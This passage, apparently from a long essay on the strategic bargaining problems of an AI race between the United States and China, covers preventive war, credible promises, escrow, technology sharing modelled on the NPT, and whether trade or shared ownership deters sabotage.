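Powell traces preventive war to this problem, which Fearon had also seen in rising states. A rising state can offer its rival everything it has now, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less in the future than it could then take by force. Its offer may therefore be worth less than what the rival could win by fighting today. Suppose the winner of an AI race would be certain to win any later war, and the fighting would destroy only 2 percent of the prize. The winner could then credibly promise the loser no more than 2 percent of the prize.

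In Powell's model, the two sides fight if the balance of power shifts from one period to the next by more than peace would save them. For patient states this happens when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. A state could still gain 50 points peacefully, 10 at a time, because no single step would meet the condition. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and transitions to democracy.

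The danger therefore depends heavily on how fast AI changes the balance of power. If Mazarr is right that superintelligence will emerge in many small steps, the rivals could adjust their deal at each step. An intelligence recursion that finished in a few months might leave them no time to adjust it.

It also matters whether the laggard can see the shift coming. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, Monteiro's summary of his work with Alexandre Debs, reports that most large and rapid shifts come from a state's own military investments. If rivals could observe those investments perfectly, a state would expect investing to provoke a preventive war, so it would not invest and there would be peace. This supports inspections, but it fits AI imperfectly because American companies build AI mainly to make money, and a government might find it harder to give up a profitable industry than a weapons program.

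### Signals that a cheat could copy

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They discuss a promise not to attack, but a promise to pay raises many of the same problems. The main difference is that a winner would have to act repeatedly to keep a promise to pay, rather than just refrain from attacking.

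They identify two obstacles. The first is the power-shift problem: how a state behaves while others can restrain it may be a poor guide to what it would do once they can't. Penalties that seem large today could also look trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. But a richer winner could also pay a fixed sum more easily. A fixed percentage would not become easier to pay, and a laggard that feared falling ever further behind would probably want a percentage.

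The second obstacle is the type-shift problem. A state's "type" is how much it would want to exploit its advantage, and this can change when new leaders take office or the old ones get used to power. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival should refrain from fighting only if the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive is at most c/V, where c is what the rival loses by fighting now and V is what it loses if the other side exploits its advantage. With the promise of 30, the laggard loses 5 by fighting and 25 if the promise is broken, so it can tolerate up to a one-in-five chance that the other side turns aggressive, which is equivalent to the 80 percent threshold above.

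Long-term promises are especially vulnerable to such changes. If there were a 2 percent chance each year that a new government would end the payments for good, they would have only about a 55 percent chance of lasting 30 years. A promise not to attack also has to survive every change of government. A later government could resume payments, but an attack may do permanent damage.

A leader might try to prove its sincerity by spending money. International relations scholars use the term "sunk cost" for a cost that a state pays immediately, whatever it does later. An installment cost also doesn't depend on what the state does, but it falls due in the future. The political scientist Kai Quek gives the example of a military base abroad, where building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an installment cost.

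Neither kind can distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one, because the aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding an early war. Suppose that war now would leave the leader with 35. A restrained leader that handed over the promised 30 would keep 70, so it would spend up to 35 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader that broke its promise would keep 95, so it would spend up to 60 and would match whatever the restrained leader was willing to spend.

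But money paid to the laggard has some value even when it proves nothing about the leader. Suppose the leader pays 10 of the promised 30 before the race is over. If the laggard waited and the leader cheated, the laggard would then get 15 instead of 5, so it would need to be only 67 percent confident of receiving the rest. This works only if the laggard would lose the 10 by attacking, because a payment it could keep either way would not discourage an attack.

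### Penalties for breaking a promise

A state ties its hands when it acts to increase the penalty it would face for breaking a promise. For example, a president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and foreign governments would hold a breach against him. Patell and Guest find that this can work if the penalty exceeds what even an aggressive state would gain from breaking its word. It would usually work by giving any state, aggressive or not, a reason to keep its promise, rather than by showing whether the leading state is aggressive.

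They doubt that reputation alone could impose such a large penalty. American voters might not mind their government breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited. Foreign governments normally punish a state by refusing to cooperate with it later, but a state with a decisive advantage might not need their cooperation. It would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant instead of leading by consent, though probably not enough to make its promises credible.

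Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several smaller measures. Congress could require the president to consult it before using force, and could close loopholes that let a president keep covert operations from most of its members. The government could appoint military leaders with a record of restraint. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Some of these steps could backfire, since new rules for AI weapons might make rivals think such weapons were close.

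Requiring Congress to approve both first strikes and payments gives opponents another chance to block either one. This can make a promise not to strike first easier to keep, but a promise to share money harder to keep. A law could make the payments automatic unless Congress voted to stop them, but a later Congress could repeal it. Payments would also depend on the companies that earned the profits, which might move their operations or challenge the tax in court.

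### Removing the option to cheat

A winner can't break a promise if it no longer has the means to. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a measure that removes those means. For example, the United States might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to dominate another country, or that refuse to help dominate one even when the government orders them to.

Such a guarantee would be very hard to provide. Developers can't yet make models refuse requests reliably. Rivals would have to confirm that every system they knew about had these limits and that no secret systems existed. A system that refused to design weapons might still make a scientific discovery that the military could use. It might also help build a successor without the same limits. Developers could try to make each generation pass its restrictions on to the next, but this could make mistakes harder to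 correct and let someone lock in bad principles.

Another possibility is a weapon that works only in defense, which Patell and Guest call an active shield. It would have to detect whether an enemy had attacked, and either side might try to fool it. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler, since it would only have to track its own location. But such weapons would reassure rivals only if they made up most of the American arsenal.

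None of this would make a winner pay. A winner that couldn't attack could still stop sending money, although a loser that was safe from attack might keep enough leverage to demand it. The closest equivalent for payments would be to give the laggard the source of the income in advance, such as shares in AI companies, but the winner's government could still seize the shares or tax away the dividends.

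Automatic punishment may work better for enforcing payments than for deterring a first strike. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that would cut the power to important military data centers if it detected an American first strike. They compare it to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which a complaint of serious noncompliance would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to continue relief. A rival might fake evidence of a first strike, but it is fairly easy to check whether a payment has arrived. It would be harder to tell whether the winner had hidden some of its profits to reduce what it owed.

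### Money and chips in escrow

Patell and Guest see more potential in reducible costs, which a state pays in advance but can recover if it behaves as promised. The United States could put money or other assets in escrow, where an independent third party would hold them and return them only if the country kept its word. Unlike a damaged reputation, the loss of a deposit doesn't depend on anyone else's willingness to punish the winner.

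The first difficulty is deciding when to return the deposit. If the holder gave it back on a fixed date, the United States could wait until the next day and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest using something that could stay in escrow indefinitely while its owner kept using it. For example, American companies could keep many of their AI chips in a country that Washington had little control over and operate them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy them. Plan A's proposal for data centers in Mongolia relies on a similar idea. Alternatively, the holder could return the deposit some years after the United States reached an agreed level of AI capability, which would give its rivals time to catch up or negotiate a new arrangement.

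A deposit large enough to restrain a dominant power may also be more than any government would agree to hand over. If AI later made the economy ten times larger, a deposit that had equaled 25 percent of the prize would be worth only 2.5 percent of it. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts.

The third difficulty is that a country strong enough to dominate its rivals might also be strong enough to take the deposit back. The holder could reduce this risk by destroying the assets as soon as it noticed an attack. The United States would then have to strike its rival and the holder at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

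Escrow could secure a promise to pay better than a promise not to attack. Destroying an attacker's chips gives its victim nothing, but a deposit of money could go to a laggard that had not received its share. In the earlier example, a deposit of 20 would leave the laggard with 25 even if the winner cheated, so the laggard would have no reason to fight, whether or not it trusted the winner. A deposit of more than 25 would also remove the winner's reason to cheat. The holder of the deposit would have to be neutral, because the laggard would benefit from falsely claiming a breach.

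### How much trust is enough

Patell and Guest concede that these measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. But they think real governments will be much less sure. A rival might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that American leaders would exploit it. It might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case restraint would only have to last until then. Measures that make an attack or a broken promise somewhat less likely may therefore be enough to prevent a war.

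The laggard that was promised 30 can accept up to a 20 percent chance of ending up with 5. Suppose it thinks the leader has a 40 percent chance of becoming dominant, and that a leader that did not become dominant would pay because the laggard could still retaliate. The laggard then needs to be only 50 percent confident that a dominant leader would pay. If the chance of dominance is 20 percent or less, the laggard can accept the risk of waiting even if it is sure that a dominant leader would cheat.

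This makes partial trust more useful than it first appears, but a promise may still fail when it matters most. As the leader's success became more certain, the trust required would climb back toward 80 percent, so the laggard would want stronger assurances when the leader had less reason to provide them.

### What happened to states that disarmed

When Ukraine became independent in 1991, it inherited a large Soviet nuclear arsenal, although Moscow still controlled the launch codes. Ukraine wanted security guarantees in return for giving up the weapons, but it received assurances instead (Euromaidan Press, 2014). The United States also became more flexible about releasing aid for disarmament, and Ukraine ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1994.

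On December 5, 1994, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine, promising to respect its borders, not to use force against it, and not to coerce it economically (*Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty*, 1994). They also promised to seek help from the United Nations Security Council, where Russia had a veto, if Ukraine became a victim of aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used". If anyone questioned whether a signatory had kept its commitments, the signatories only had to consult each other. The memorandum did not require anyone to defend Ukraine and set no penalty for breaking it.

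Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Western governments punished Russia for breaking its promise by imposing sanctions and arming Ukraine, but the prospect of such punishment had not deterred it. The case also fits the type-shift problem, since Boris Yeltsin signed the memorandum and Vladimir Putin broke it. In December 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry, citing the memorandum, said it would accept no substitute for full membership of NATO.

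Libya gave up its early-stage nuclear weapons program in 2003. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro report that Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly asked for and received assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. In 2011, after an uprising began, the United States and its allies bombed his forces, and rebels captured and killed him. Cebul and colleagues say the United States "arguably" broke its word. American leaders could reply that they acted to protect civilians under a United Nations resolution, in circumstances nobody had foreseen in 2003, but that reply would do little to reassure a state deciding whether to disarm.

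In March 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as a trick that had left the country open to attack. Libya's fate may have made North Korea's government less willing to give up its nuclear weapons, but it can't explain why North Korea built them, because North Korea had already tested them in 2006 and 2009.

These well-known failures are not a representative sample. Belarus and Kazakhstan received similar assurances in 1994, and Russia has not invaded either. President Kennedy promised in 1962 not to invade Cuba, and the United States kept that promise for the rest of the Cold War, although Cuba had a nuclear-armed ally throughout. Ukraine and Libya are also only indirect evidence about payments. Both received some of the material benefits they had been offered (aid for Ukraine and sanctions relief for Libya). Outside powers could deliver these within a few years,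 whereas the promise of safety had to last indefinitely.

### Whether anyone punishes a broken promise

Cebul and colleagues ran an experiment on how power and past behavior affect trust. They asked 1,028 Americans to imagine that China demanded recognition of its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan controls and calls the Senkakus. Some read that China had the stronger military in the region, and others that the United States did. Each also read that China had either honored an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed for more.

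Chinese superiority made participants more likely to believe China's threats but less likely to believe its assurance that it would leave American forces alone if the United States gave in. On a five-point scale, superiority lowered trust in the assurance by about 0.18, while a record of restraint raised it by about 0.34. A good record can therefore help a powerful state to be believed, though regional superiority is far less than a decisive advantage. Brown University's *The Art of Coercion*, a summary of a book by the political scientist Reid Pauly, describes a similar "assurance dilemma", in which making threats more credible makes the accompanying assurances less so.

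The Vietnam scenario did not separate distrust of a promise-breaker from fear of an aggressive neighbor. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, addressed this by asking 1,515 American adults about a future military buildup by China or Japan. Takei told only some of them that the buildup departed from an earlier commitment to peace. This information reduced the share who thought they would believe China's later commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the share fell by only 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

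But Takei found no clear effect on participants' willingness to work with either government. People might still do business with a country that broke its word, even if they trusted it less. A winner that controlled the best AI systems would then face a weaker penalty for breaking its promise, since other countries would still want to use those systems.

Punishment at home is no more certain. In a 2014 experiment, 53 percent of Americans approved of a president who intervened in a foreign war after threatening to, but only 41 percent approved of one who intervened after promising to stay out. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022), which Takei wrote with Phil Paolino, repeated the experiment in 2021 and found no penalty for breaking the promise. Takei calls the evidence mixed, because another experiment did find that people punish leaders for breaking a commitment to peace. Even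 if the public would punish a broken promise, this would reassure a rival only if the rival expected it.

None of these experiments involved a broken promise to share money. A president who breaks a promise to stay out of a war exposes his country to casualties and expense, whereas one who stopped paying China would save American taxpayers money. He could probably find a justification, too. When participants in the 2014 experiment read that the president had changed his mind because of new information, approval rose to 51 percent and the penalty almost disappeared.

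## Which kinds of sharing slow a race and which speed it up

A laggard that has stopped racing can threaten to start again if the leader doesn't share the gains. The strength of that threat depends on the laggard's remaining chance of winning, and sharing money, access or technology affects that chance differently.

If a laggard agrees to hold back in exchange for money, the money does little for its AI program at first. The leader moves further ahead, and the laggard can prevent this only by spending the money on its own program, which would break the deal. API access to the leader's models is useful to the laggard's hospitals and companies, but its engineers learn little from it about how to build such models, unless they manage to distill them. Technology, such as training methods, model weights or chips, helps the laggard's program directly. This makes it the most dangerous thing to share,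 but it may also leave the laggard strong enough to make the leader keep its word.

### How shared technology could hold a deal together

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a deal of this kind. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they are not building weapons. In the model, two states accumulate units of AI knowledge. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a new unit. Any new unit may turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race, but nobody knows in advance how many units it will take. Once one state wins, it receives a benefit in every period and the loser bears a cost.

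Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. If both states have a discovery, they split its benefit equally, but if only the leader has it, the leader gets the whole benefit. Research by either state may cause an accident that harms both. At the end of each period, the leader can give the laggard any number of the discoveries that the laggard lacks. These carry no risk of an accident, because the leader has already tested them.

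Under the deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older unit whenever it discovers a new one. If the leader has 10 units and the laggard has 8, the leader hands over the ninth when it discovers the eleventh, so the gap stays at two. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, both states go back to pursuing their own interests, which usually means racing.

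The leader gains because it is certain to win, and the laggard gains knowledge without paying for research. Both face fewer accidents, since only one of them is experimenting. The gap between them never grows, so the laggard's threat to resume racing does not weaken over time.

Paying a laggard not to race can fail because the leader's advantage grows in the meantime. Suppose the laggard would give up racing, paid or not, once it was five units behind. The leader would then stop paying at five. A laggard that was four units behind would expect this and start racing while it still had a chance. The leader, expecting a race at four, would see no point in paying at three. The same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, so the two never make a deal. A single large payment in advance doesn't help, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

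Stafford and Trager find that payments fail but sharing technology works when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off. If discoveries are slow, even a laggard close to giving up can expect many more payments, so it may keep to the deal. For some parameter values in the model, both kinds of deal work, and for others only payments do.

Sharing technology also keeps the leader well behaved only until it wins. In the model, the laggard can do nothing after the breakthrough but suffer the harm of losing. It accepts this because racing would be expensive and would probably fail. A laggard that feared conquest might not accept it, and would have the most reason to break the deal when the breakthrough looked close. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar weakness in verification, which slows the race during development but makes the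 final stage less stable.

### When the gap is too small or too large

A leader can offer to share its discoveries if the laggard agrees not to race, but a laggard close behind may prefer to race, and a leader far ahead may see no need to share. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period and has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery worth 0.9 per period. One discovery in ten brings transformative AI, after which the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. The deal works only if the laggard is exactly two units behind. At one unit the laggard would rather race, and at three or more the leader would rather keep its discoveries.

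This middle range matters when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a laggard with no chance of winning the race would keep doing research. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a deal, and if they are worth a great deal, no deal is possible however far behind the laggard is.

Lower stakes can make agreement harder. If the cost of losing in the example falls from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept a deal at any distance, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share. A promise to share the final prize could therefore undermine an agreement to share technology along the way, because the leader would also fear losing less.

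It is hard to tell whether the American lead over China falls in the right range, because nobody can count real discoveries in equal units. Stafford and Trager suggest the leader could instead hand over all its research up to a certain date. This rule would be easier to write into an agreement, but a year-old result might be worthless in one field and dangerous in another.

### When the rivals cannot see everything

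If the leader cannot detect secret research, a laggard can cheat by trying to overtake the leader while it keeps receiving technology. But it has to pay for its research, it cannot openly use what it discovers, and an accident would expose it. Stafford and Trager find that the laggard does better not to cheat for some parameter values in their model, for example when transformative AI is probably many periods away or accidents are very harmful.

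If the laggard cannot see what the leader discovers, the leader can instead hand over one unit on a fixed schedule, but this deal is more fragile. After a run of bad luck the leader may have nothing left to give, and the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating, so the deal may collapse even though both sides kept it. Stafford and Trager consider only cases where one side is unable to see what the other is doing, whereas American and Chinese officials would each be unsure what the other's laboratories were doing.

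Newer models also allow for imperfect monitoring, but its speed matters more in them. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat within a year is enough to deter cheating on a pause, provided the other side can still respond in time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that when the risk of disaster is moderate, two firms can keep to a safe pace only if hidden progress is detected quickly. But faster monitoring can also backfire. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms that only partly trust each other may respond to better monitoring by each waiting for the other to stop first.

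### When catching up makes a race worse

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask what happens when a laggard catches up without promising anything in return. In their model, states gradually learn more about a dangerous technology and choose when to deploy it. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version it understands better. Deploying the powerful version makes the state more likely to win the race but also makes a disaster more likely.

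In a simplified version of their reasoning, a disaster does each state 1 unit of harm and losing the race does it e units, where e measures enmity. A laggard that waits will certainly lose. If it deploys a crude system now, it has a 39 percent chance of winning, an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a 50 percent chance of losing without causing one. Its expected harm is 0.11 + 0.5e if it deploys and e if it waits, so it deploys if e is above 0.22.

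If the laggard catches up, it can build an equally effective system that it understands better, with only a 1 percent chance of disaster. It could instead wait until the technology is safe, which would give it an even chance of winning if its rival waited too. Its average loss would be 0.5e if it waited and 0.01 + 0.25e if it deployed, so it deploys if e is above 0.04.

Catching up therefore adds danger when e is between 0.04 and 0.22, because a state that would have stayed out now deploys. Above 0.22, it reduces the danger, because the state would have deployed anyway and can now do so more safely. This assumes that equal rivals don't pursue an even more powerful and riskier version. In the full model, too, a close race is more dangerous when enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, and safer when enmity is high and the laggard is capable.

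Even sharing safety research can make disaster more likely. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, where enmity between two states is fairly low, both deploy their most powerful systems whenever the chance of disaster in each attempt is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, both hold off while one is behind, and they choose weaker versions if it catches up. A discovery that cut this risk from 21 to 16 percent would make each attempt safer but raise the chance that the race ended in disaster. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait until they can make a powerful system much safer, or improve the safety of weaker systems first. Lower enmity never increases the danger in their model.

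### Why the two models differ

In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares just enough to keep the gap constant, and only while the laggard does no research. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, sharing closes the gap and requires nothing of the laggard in return.

The models also differ in whether states can respond to each other's past actions. In *The IAEA Solution*, states can punish a broken deal by racing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* rules out such responses because it considers only strategies that depend on how much each state currently knows. It also has no option to share and no cost of research, which removes two of the laggard's reasons to accept a deal. The two results are therefore compatible. Shared technology can slow a race if it replaces the laggard's own research, but speed one up if it only adds to that research.

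Newer models support this distinction. Roussel and colleagues find that when two rivals are nearly level, both tend to race unless they think losing control would be very harmful. When the gap is larger, the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. Helping the laggard catch up could therefore make the leader race too.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, letting a rival catch up can end the race. When the danger is high enough, the leader may pause until the follower catches up, and both then advance no faster than safety research allows. This works only if the follower also slows down. In one example where the follower keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3448 from racing at once and 0.3396 from slowing to the pace of safety research until they are level and then racing again, so it races at once.

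The effect of sharing also depends on what the leader shares. In Gan's model of a pause, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer and fewer new ideas to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Sharing chips could therefore weaken a pause more than sharing old ideas. Matched safety research has the opposite effect, extending the period in which the pause can hold from 18.9 to 25.5 months. The scenario is illustrative, but the difference between chips and old ideas doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

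At the other extreme, complete sharing of discoveries could remove the contest. In one scenario in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three laboratories that keep their discoveries private get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If each published every discovery at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would choose together. The dangerous period would then last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent. But a delay in publishing or a secret project would bring back part of the contest, and the model doesn't include foreign rivals who could use the published work. Plan A, which would make all AI research public, would depend on preventing secret projects everywhere.

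Sharing also reveals how far ahead the leader is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety sharply to win when they learn they are close. Knowing the gap usually makes the race safer overall, but not when a small lead is likely to decide who wins.

### The nuclear bargain

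In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states could grow greatly within a decade. About 40 countries have since become able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager think this is partly because of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most states gave up such weapons and gained help with civilian nuclear technology.

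By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should forbid transferring nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. Some were close enough to building a bomb that the superpowers particularly wanted them to join. The superpowers revised the draft from 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968. Article IV commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

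The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty arose in conditions like the middle range of Stafford and Trager's model. Some states were close enough to the bomb to worry the superpowers, but most were far enough behind to value help with nuclear energy more than a costly weapons program. The historian Dane Swango denies that the treaty traded technology for restraint. He argues that the United States had not committed to helping states that gave up the bomb, and that it shared technology with some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was still essential to persuade other states to accept the treaty.

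The link became more explicit after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Most major suppliers began to require recipients to join nonproliferation agreements. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join the NPT. Help from the IAEA can also make reactors safer and nuclear material harder to steal, which benefits neighboring countries too.

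But civilian aid may also have spread the ability to build weapons. Stafford and Trager cite work by Matthew Fuhrmann and others suggesting that states that receive nuclear assistance are more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually get them. Critics debated this with Fuhrmann in *International Security* in 2010. One difficulty is that a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor, so the desire for weapons may have led to the aid rather than resulted from it. Another is that some aid, such as help with enriching uranium or separating plutonium, brings a state much closer to a bomb than help with medical isotopes does. Matthew Kroenig, who took part in the debate, had studied this more sensitive kind of assistance.

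Fuhrmann also found that joining the NPT makes a state less likely to start a weapons program. But states with no interest in the bomb may be more willing to join, so this doesn't prove that the treaty restrained them. American promises of protection gave some countries another reason to do without nuclear weapons. The evidence supports aid with conditions and inspections more than aid alone, but it doesn't show how many countries would have built weapons without the bargain.

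The treaty is also a limited precedent for a deal between the United States and China, because it was mainly a bargain between states that already had nuclear weapons and states that did not. The United States and the Soviet Union kept deploying more nuclear warheads until the late 1980s, when they began to reduce them. The closest parallel for AI would be an agreement in which the United States and China helped other countries that agreed to stay out of the race.

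### What a leader could safely give

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on a few steps that a weapons program needs, such as enriching uranium. AI has no equally clear boundary between civilian and military uses, because the training methods and chips that produce a better medical AI can also produce an AI that is better at designing weapons. In Stafford and Trager's model, every unit of shared knowledge brings the recipient closer to transformative AI.

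Suppose the winner of a race would get 100 and the loser 10, and ignore the danger of disaster. A laggard with a 20 percent chance of winning expects 28 from racing. If it would get only 10 by stopping, the leader could persuade it to stop by offering benefits worth 18 that it would lose by racing. If the leader instead gives the laggard chips that raise its chance of winning to 35 percent, racing becomes worth 41.5. The laggard keeps the chips whether or not it races, so they give it no reason to stop, and the leader would have to offer further benefits worth 31.5 to persuade it.

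Finished medicines add very little to a rival's ability to race. The leader can share a drug or its design without handing over the model that invented it, a model that might also help someone design a pathogen. Once a design exists, sharing it costs the leader little beyond lost sales and may save many lives abroad. This is an advantage over giving money, which costs the leader as much as the rival receives.

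Metered access to the leader's model is riskier. The leader can refuse dangerous requests and cut off a country that breaks the agreement, but the laggard's engineers could still use the model to write software or speed up research, and they might train their own model on its outputs. An older or specialized model would reduce these risks, but it would be worth less.

Defensive tools could be worth more to a rival that fears attack. Better protection for hospitals and power grids, or earlier warning of epidemics, would make losing the race less frightening and so reduce what *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls enmity. But some defenses also help an attacker. A system that finds weaknesses in a country's own software can also find them in other countries' software, and a missile defense could protect a state from retaliation after it struck first. Vaccines and repairs to widely used software are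 safer to share than the systems that produced them.

These benefits could probably persuade a country with little chance of winning to stay out of the race, since it would give up little by doing so. But the leader would also gain less from that country's restraint, because the country was unlikely to win anyway. China would be harder to persuade. Its companies already build models only months behind the best American ones, so access to an older American model would add little.

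If the American lead grew, access would become more valuable, but China would be less able to insist on receiving it. Sharing money, medicines or metered access has this weakness because none of them helps the laggard keep up. Assets in escrow could give the laggard some protection. Otherwise the leader would have to keep sharing enough technology for the laggard to remain a credible competitor, which governments that restrict chip exports want to prevent.

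## Whether trade and shared ownership deter sabotage

A state that trails in AI but owns part of the leader's AI industry would lose money by damaging it. A state whose factories need a rival's chips, or whose hospitals run on the rival's models, would also harm itself by destroying them. Shares have an advantage over a promise to pay the loser, because they can be transferred before anyone has won.

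Suppose the leader's AI industry is worth 1,000 and the laggard owns 20 percent of it. An attack that halved the industry's value would cost the laggard 100. If setting the leader back is worth 60 to the laggard, it does better not to attack. But if the laggard expects a 70 percent chance that the leader will confiscate its shares whether or not it attacks, the attack costs it only 30 on average and becomes worthwhile. With these numbers, the stake stops deterring an attack once the chance of confiscation rises above 40 percent.

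Confiscation strengthens the deterrent if only attackers have to fear it. If the leader would respond to an attack by taking the laggard's remaining shares, attacking would cost the laggard the full 200. But the threat would fail if the leader didn't know who was responsible, or if the laggard sold its shares beforehand. A sudden sale of a fifth of the industry would alert everyone, but a government that held its shares through many funds could sell them gradually.

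Stakes of this size do less to prevent a race. In the earlier example of two equal rivals, the winner gets 100 and the loser 10. If each rival owned 20 percent of the other, the winner would get 82 and the loser 28. Racing against a careful rival would still be worth 59.2, more than the 55 each could expect if both were careful. Care would become the better choice only if each owned about a third of the other.

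### Trade and war

There is no record of great powers owning large parts of each other's AI industries, so the nearest evidence comes from trade. The best-known case that trade keeps the peace is John Oneal and Bruce Russett's *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997). They compared pairs of states year by year from 1950 to 1985, almost 21,000 observations, to see which pairs had militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. They measured each pair's trade with each other as a share of each state's economy and used the lower figure, because the less dependent state is freer to use force. Pairs with more trade had fewer disputes, even after they controlled for democracy, alliances and relative power. In *Triangulating Peace* (2001), which uses data going back to 1886, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in this measure cut the annual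 risk of a dispute by roughly 40 percent.

Katherine Barbieri had found the opposite for 1870 to 1938 in *Economic Interdependence* (1996). Pairs of countries that traded extensively were more likely to have militarized disputes, and trade had no clear effect on full-scale wars.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as dependence. Barbieri measured trade with a partner as a share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett measured it as a share of the country's income. Suppose a poor country's foreign trade equals 5 percent of its income, and 60 percent of that trade is with one neighbor. Suppose also that a port city's foreign trade equals 150 percent of its income, and 10 percent of that trade is with the same neighbor. The poor country is six times as dependent on the neighbor by Barbieri's measure, but the port city is five times as dependent by Oneal and Russett's, because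 its trade with the neighbor equals 15 percent of its income, compared with 3 percent for the poor country.

The result also depends on the statistical method. Nathaniel Beck, Jonathan Katz and Richard Tucker (1998) reanalyzed Oneal and Russett's data to allow for the tendency of pairs that have long been at peace to stay at peace, and the effect of trade disappeared. Oneal and Russett found it again with other methods. Countries also trade less when they expect to fight, so low trade may result from hostility. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny (2004) estimated the effects in both directions at once and found only that conflict reduces trade. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) changed the controls for countries' size and distance from each other, and found that trade reduces conflict as well. Trade probably does make conflict somewhat less likely, but the size of the effect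 is too uncertain to base a security policy on.

Trade between two countries can be a weaker deterrent to war when they also trade with others. In *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig used data from 1950 to 2000 and found that trade between two countries made war between them less likely, but that their trade with other countries made it more likely. A country with many trading partners loses less by fighting one of them. Similarly, China would lose less by attacking American AI if Chinese models could do most of the same work.

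Erik Gartzke's research on capital markets bears more directly on ownership. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), he found that countries with fewer restrictions on moving money across their borders had fewer disputes. His analysis for a 2005 report on economic freedom found that countries with the least free economies were about 14 times as prone to conflict as those with the freest, though the two groups also differ in many other ways. Gartzke thinks open markets help governments show their resolve. Threatening a neighbor frightens investors, so a government that persists while its markets fall is probably serious, and its rival can learn this without a war. Hoon Lee and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell (2012) studied countries with territorial disputes and found that more direct investment between them lowered the risk of serious violence.

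Dale Copeland argues that expected future trade matters more than current trade. A dependent state that expects trade to continue has a lot to lose from war, but one that expects its rival to cut it off may decide to fight while it still can. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), he examined 40 periods of great-power politics since 1790 and judged that economic ties played a significant part in about three quarters of them. Japan got about four-fifths of its oil from the United States until the summer of 1941, when Washington froze Japanese assets and stopped the oil. Japan's reserves would shrink every month it waited, so its dependence became a reason to attack. Copeland's judgments rest on his reading of what leaders were thinking, which historians dispute. But his argument fits the example of the 20 percent stake, which deters little if its owner expects to lose it anyway.

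### Europe in 1914 and after 1945

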